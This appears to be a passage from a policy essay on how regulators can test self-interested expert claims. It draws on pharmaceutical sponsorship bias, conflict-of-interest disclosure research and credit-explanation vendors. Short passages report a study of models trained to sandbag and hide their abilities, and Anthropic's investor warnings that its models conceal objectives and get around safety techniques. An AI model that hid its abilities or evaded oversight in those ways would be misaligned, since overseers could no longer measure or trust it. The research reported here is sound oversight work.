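The best-known comparison is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), published by Cochrane, an international network that pools medical research. It covered 75 studies, which compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

| Outcome | How often it occurred in industry-funded studies, relative to others | Plausible range |
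|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on a treatment's benefits | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable results on its harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions that agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

A review found that industry-funded studies reported favourable results on benefits 27% more often than other studies did. For harms, the estimated range for the ratio between the two groups includes 1, so funding may make no difference. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* recounts that an earlier version of the review had found industry-funded studies less likely to report harms.

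Poor methods did not explain the gap. The industry-funded studies were about as sound as the others on the usual checklist, and they did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing which treatment each patient was getting. A company can follow good procedures and still compare its drug with a weak rival, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. It may also fund treatments that already look promising, which would produce some of the gap without any bias.

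*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* gives more recent figures. Results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials that industry alone funded (92%) and in 85 of 106 trials with mixed funding (80%). All 409 trials had some industry funding, and heavily cited trials are probably more successful than most, so these figures can't show how independent trials would have turned out.

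### Why an average can't correct one study

Suppose 55 out of 100 independent studies of some treatments are favourable. With a ratio of 1.27, about 70 out of 100 industry-funded studies would be. If funding caused the whole difference, 55 of those 70 would have been favourable anyway, and the other 15 were favourable because of the sponsor. An official who has one of the 70 can't tell which group it belongs to. She also can't correct for the funding by taking 27% off the reported benefit, because the ratio compares how often studies are favourable, not how much they exaggerate.

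*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) measured exaggeration by comparing journal articles on 12 antidepressants with the FDA's own files on the same drugs. The FDA had judged 38 of 74 trials (51%) positive. Companies and researchers had left 23 trials unpublished and presented some of the others more favourably than the FDA had, so 94% of the trials in the journals appeared positive. The published articles made the drugs look 32% more effective on average, with a range of 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

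An official who corrected every drug's published effect for the average inflation of 32% would still be wrong about most of them. Two drugs might each have a true effect of 0.30 on some scale, with one inflated in the journals by 69%, to 0.51, and the other by 11%, to 0.33. Dividing both by 1.32 gives 0.38 and 0.25, which is still too high for the first drug and too low for the second, whose maker hardly exaggerated.

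A vendor could also cancel out a fixed discount by exaggerating more, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. There are too few independent tests of AI explanation tools to calculate a discount for them. Even where the average exaggeration is known, it is only a good reason to check a vendor's study and can't replace that check.

### A duty to hand over every result

Turner and colleagues could make their comparison because drug companies must give the FDA trial results they would rather not publish. Without such a duty, even careful reviewers can't get the data they need. *Negative pressure wound therapy* examines a treatment that applies suction to wounds, where one manufacturer had sponsored about two-thirds of the randomised trials. The reviewers could not get the results of unpublished trials and had too little data to say how sponsorship had affected the field.

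Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of many clinical trials to register them and post the results publicly, usually within a year of the trial's end. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported 41% on time and 64% at all. The government could fine sponsors that did not comply but had not done so.

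A credit regulator could similarly require any vendor that cites a fidelity score to disclose every test it ran on the tool, with the baseline, data and fidelity measure used in each. This would expose a vendor that ran five tests and published only the best result.

A requirement to report all test results would be harder to enforce than in medicine. A drug trial takes years and involves hospitals and patients, so outsiders can find out that it happened, but an engineer can quickly rerun an explanation tool and delete the output. Vendors might also test less if they had to report whatever they found. A narrower rule may work better. The vendor would tell the agency in advance which test it will rely on, and the agency would ignore any other score.

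### Testing what the vendor did not choose

A test can mislead regulators when the seller knows what it will involve. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed US laboratory tests because their software detected the test and turned up the pollution controls. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the Environmental Protection Agency. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring cars' exhaust during ordinary driving.

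NIST has tested commercial face recognition software for many years. Companies submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the companies have never seen and publishes the scores by company name. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers and found that many matched photographs of different people far more often in some demographic groups than in others, sometimes by a factor of 10 to 100. Buyers could compare products, and companies couldn't dismiss the findings as a rival's claims.

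Companies decide whether to take part in NIST's tests and which version of their software to send, and the choice of version can matter a lot. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on a popular chatbot ranking before releasing Llama 4. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competing developer, so they had an interest in criticising the ranking. However, the ranking's operators acknowledged that they let companies test models privately.

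The FinRegLab study partly avoided this problem for credit explanations by testing vendors' tools on models the researchers had built. A regulator could go further and test a vendor's tool on the lender's own model, as the lender uses it.

Vendors sometimes support outside checks. Upstart (2024) told the US Treasury that voluntary certification of vendors' models, overseen by regulators, would help small banks that can't afford to validate the models themselves. That is true, but certification would also help Upstart sell to those banks. A vendor with poor explanations could decline to apply if certification stayed voluntary. And a bank couldn't use a certificate for accurate predictions to determine whether its denial notices were true.

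### Declaring interests can backfire

Disclosure is the easiest remedy to adopt. The agency adds a box to its comment form where commenters say who pays them. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested whether disclosure helps people who receive advice. Participants estimated the value of a jar of coins they saw briefly from a distance. Advisers who had a closer look sent them a suggestion. Some advisers earned more if the participant's estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

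Advisers with no conflict suggested about $16 on average. Those who gained from high estimates suggested about $20 when the estimators did not know this, and about $24 when they did. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice, but by too little. Their average estimate was about $18, compared with $17 among those who were not told of the conflict and $14 among those whose advisers had none. Disclosure left estimators worse off, perhaps because advisers felt free to exaggerate after giving a warning, or exaggerated to offset the discount they expected.

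These participants were students who had no way to check the jar, whereas an agency's staff can look things up and will hear from the same vendor again. Disclosure can also prevent some conflicts of interest. Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so if they would have to disclose it.

A professor can turn down a consulting fee, but Zest's commercial interest comes from its business, which is selling explanations. Staff at the consumer bureau presumably knew that already. Disclosure would therefore add most where the interest is hard to see, as in the FDA consultation, where researchers had to search for the industry ties of ten commenters. A useful disclosure form would also have commenters state who funded the research they cite, since a physician whom no company pays can still cite a manufacturer's study.

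### Waivers for people the agency needs

US law generally bars government advisers from working on a matter in which they have a financial interest. An agency can waive the rule if it decides that its need for the adviser's knowledge outweighs the risk from the conflict. The FDA has often granted such waivers to members of the committees that advise it on new drugs.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie et al., 2006) covers 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At least one adviser declared a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of advisers stepped aside. Removing everyone with a conflict would have made many votes less favourable to the drug, but would not have changed the outcome of any vote.

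Pham-Kanter (2014) looked at a longer period in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*. Advisers with no ties voted for the sponsor's position 52% of the time, compared with 63% for those with ties only to the sponsor and 84% for those who sat on advisory boards only for the sponsor. Advisers with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not show this tendency to favor the sponsor.

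A ban on all commercial ties would exclude many experts whose votes were no more favourable than anyone else's. In 2007 Congress ordered the FDA to grant fewer conflict-of-interest waivers each year, but it dropped the limit in 2012. A more precise rule would bar people who depend on a single interested company and accept those who have worked for several.

Discounting self-interested expertise would be difficult in mechanistic interpretability, because a handful of companies employ much of the field's expertise. An agency can still let company researchers answer questions without giving them a part in its decisions. For example, Anthropic's researchers could explain to a committee what their methods detect, then leave while others decide what the law should require. European standards committees don't separate these roles, because the companies' engineers help write the standards.

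### Penalties, and a duty to correct

Lying to a US federal agency about something material is already a crime. But the law does little about most technical claims, because prosecutors would have to prove what an engineer believed about her own product.

Advertising law is stricter because it requires companies to have evidence before they make factual claims to customers. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when independent testing had found 53% on general text. The proposed order required the company to have reliable evidence for any such future claim. An agency could apply the same principle to consultation responses by asking vendors to attach evidence for each factual claim about performance or label it as opinion.

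Heavy penalties would have drawbacks. People have a constitutional right to petition the US government, and a small firm or charity might stay silent rather than risk a fine over a statistic. The largest companies would be affected least because they have lawyers to vet every line.

A duty to correct would be milder. If a vendor learned that an important statement it had made was false, it would have to write to the officials who received the statement. Companies routinely do this for investors. Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026) reissued the company's risk factors "solely to correct a typographical error". As far as its critics know, Andreessen Horowitz has never written to correct its claim that the black-box problem was solved.

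### Governments that can test for themselves

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the US government created a counterpart at NIST. In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Officials who run such tests learn which questions to ask and no longer have to take a developer's description on trust.

The British institute has also tested interpretability methods. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), its researchers and outside collaborators trained some models to hide their abilities. A second team tried to identify these models, partly by reading their internal activations, but could not reliably tell them from honest ones. Methods that used the activations looked promising but raised false alarms. The institute does not sell models, so it had no product to protect when it published these results.

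Public testers have their own weaknesses. The institutes needed the developer's agreement to get early access for the 2024 tests, and depending on a developer's goodwill gives a tester a reason to soften its criticism. Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, the British one becoming the AI Security Institute, which shows how easily a government can change what its experts work on. They also recruit from the companies they test. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became the British institute's chief scientist. A rule against hiring such people would avoid this conflict of interest but leave the institute with much less knowledge.

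### Paying people with nothing to sell

Even an expert agency benefits from hearing a company's opponents. In California, groups that represent customers in cases about energy and telephone companies can claim their costs if they make a "substantial contribution" to the decision. The company pays these costs and eventually passes them on to its customers. The money arrives only after the decision, so a group must be able to pay its experts for months or years before then.

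In the 1970s, the Federal Trade Commission ran a programme that paid outside groups to take part in its rulemakings. Critics complained that the programme favoured groups that agreed with the commission's staff, and Congress restricted it in 1980. Any agency that chooses which critics to fund will face the same suspicion, so a separate body should probably choose them.

The EU helps to fund ANEC, which represents consumers on standards committees. Such support matters for the AI Act because committees like these decide what "transparent enough" will mean. Funding works best together with access to the models, because even a consumer group with a well-paid engineer can't test the explanations of a lender's model without running it. Groups with no product to sell still have positions to defend, so officials should ask them for evidence too.

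### A check that costs an afternoon

A regulator can start by comparing what a company tells her with what it tells investors, who can sue over important falsehoods. If the falsehood is in the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public, investors usually don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. For later annual reports they generally have to show intent or recklessness, but the risk of a lawsuit still gives the company reason to be careful.

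Upstart's statements to US officials and to investors don't conflict, and comparing them reveals little about explanations. In letters to US officials in 2021 and 2024, the company said a growing set of tools, including LIME, could help interpret complex models. By the second letter, FinRegLab had found in tests that LIME was close to useless on such models. In its annual report for 2024, Upstart warned investors that its AI models might "contain errors" or be "otherwise ineffective", but it did not mention explainability in its summary of the main risks. The company may not have considered wrong denial reasons a large financial risk, or may have counted them under errors or under its general warning about breaking the law.

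Upstart is more confident with lenders than with investors. On its *Fair lending* page, it promises lenders that its way of explaining outcomes "satisfies all legal and regulatory requirements". It warns investors that many of the relevant laws are still changing and that even a "perceived failure" to comply could hurt the company. Nearly every public company gives a warning like this, so it isn't an admission that the promise is false.

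The comparison is more useful on accuracy. Upstart told the Treasury in 2024 that losses on a set of its loans had differed from its forecasts by only 5% on average. In a footnote, it added that one pool had lost about 35% more than forecast and another about 17% less. Losses above and below forecast partly cancel out in the 5% figure. The average miss, regardless of direction, was about 13%.

The loans in that comparison also dated from 2017 to 2019. In the annual report, Upstart warned that loans could do worse than expected if its models failed to reflect economic conditions in time, and noted that US interest rates rose eleven times in 2022 and 2023. An official who read both documents would know to ask for the same comparison on loans made just before those rises.

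### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed to sell shares on 26 October 2026 and amended the filing a week later. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warned investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment, meaning how far its models behave as intended, "may decline as a result". It also warned that the models increasingly do its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work.

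Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, picks out the warnings that models may do so much work on their own that human reviewers can't keep up, and that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

These warnings are closer to Amodei's 2025 essay than to Anthropic's March 2025 submission to the White House, which mentioned interpretability only as an aim. They also raise the possibility that the company's measurements will get worse, which neither document mentions.

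This does not prove that Anthropic hid anything in 2025. The models changed a lot in the 19 months between the submission and the investor filing, and measuring alignment involves far more than interpretability. But an official could reasonably ask Anthropic which measurements it expects to deteriorate, and whether it still aims to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also adds a warning that the company "may imminently meet" a threshold in its own safety policy for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. Investors might well read this as good news about the product, so a risk factor can also serve as a sales pitch.

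Investor filings have a more basic limitation, which is that companies lose little by including warnings. A company that lists a danger is harder to sue if the danger comes true, so its lawyers list everything. Anthropic's risk factors ran to about 69,800 words, according to Mills, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Contrary to most of the press, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, thinks Anthropic played the danger down "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

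The risk warnings in an IPO filing are also written for investors. Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that AI needs a second prospectus about risks to everyone else. A borrower may lose a house because of a false reason on a denial notice without the vendor's shareholders losing any money, and no securities law would then require the vendor to disclose it.

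### Two objections

Some knowledge exists only inside the companies. Google DeepMind's researchers learned by building probes from sparse autoencoders that the results were disappointing, and banks learned from using explanation techniques that none worked everywhere. Regulators who refused to hear from interested parties would have missed both admissions. This is a strong argument for hearing from vendors, but it gives regulators little reason to leave their claims untested. Most of the remedies above still allow vendors to take part.

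The other objection is that demanding evidence can become a way of doing nothing. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks. They cite the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for more evidence helped to delay rules and protect industry. Hadfield-Menell has a stake in governments wanting more research, since he also co-signed the request to the White House for interpretability funding, but that doesn't change the historical examples.

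Casper and colleagues argue that the first job of regulation should be to produce evidence, and they list 15 goals for doing so. They find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US all have substantial room to do more. Their approach makes regulators responsible for acting when evidence is missing. When the US health IT office abolished its AI labels, one argument for doing so was that nobody had shown the labels to be clinically useful. On Casper and colleagues' view, a government short of evidence about AI tools should be slow to abolish a rule that produces some.

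An agency that asks a vendor for evidence can set a deadline, say in advance what it will do if the vendor sends nothing, and keep the existing duty in force until then. The burden of proof should fall mainly on whoever holds the model, since a borrower can't be expected to prove that she was given the wrong reason when the calculation is hidden from her.

### Questions for one sentence

Upstart (2021) told US financial regulators that SHAP lets it work out "which variables or variable groupings are most influential in producing credit decisions" for a particular applicant. An official could put these questions to that sentence:

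1. What result would prove it wrong? None, until Upstart defines "most influential". The fact with the largest Shapley value and the fact whose correction would help the applicant most can be different.
2. What has the vendor left out? The sentence does not give the baseline. Upstart explained SHAP as measuring the effect of removing a variable, which would describe the drop-one method just as well. It did mention that values can be negative, but the official should ask whether its ranking of denial reasons takes the sign into account.
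3. Who tested the claim, and how many times? Upstart's example of its own testing is a check that each new variable makes predictions more accurate. That is a test of the model, and the claim is about the reasons.
4. Would the vendor say this even if it were false? Probably, because banks are unlikely to buy a model whose decisions they can't explain. The sentence alone should barely change the official's mind.
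5. Who could check it, and what would they need? An outside tester with access to the model and a sample of refused applicants could repeat FinRegLab's two tests.
6. What happens if no answer comes? The official can treat the claim as unproven and keep requiring accurate reasons. If Upstart is right about its method, that duty costs it very little.
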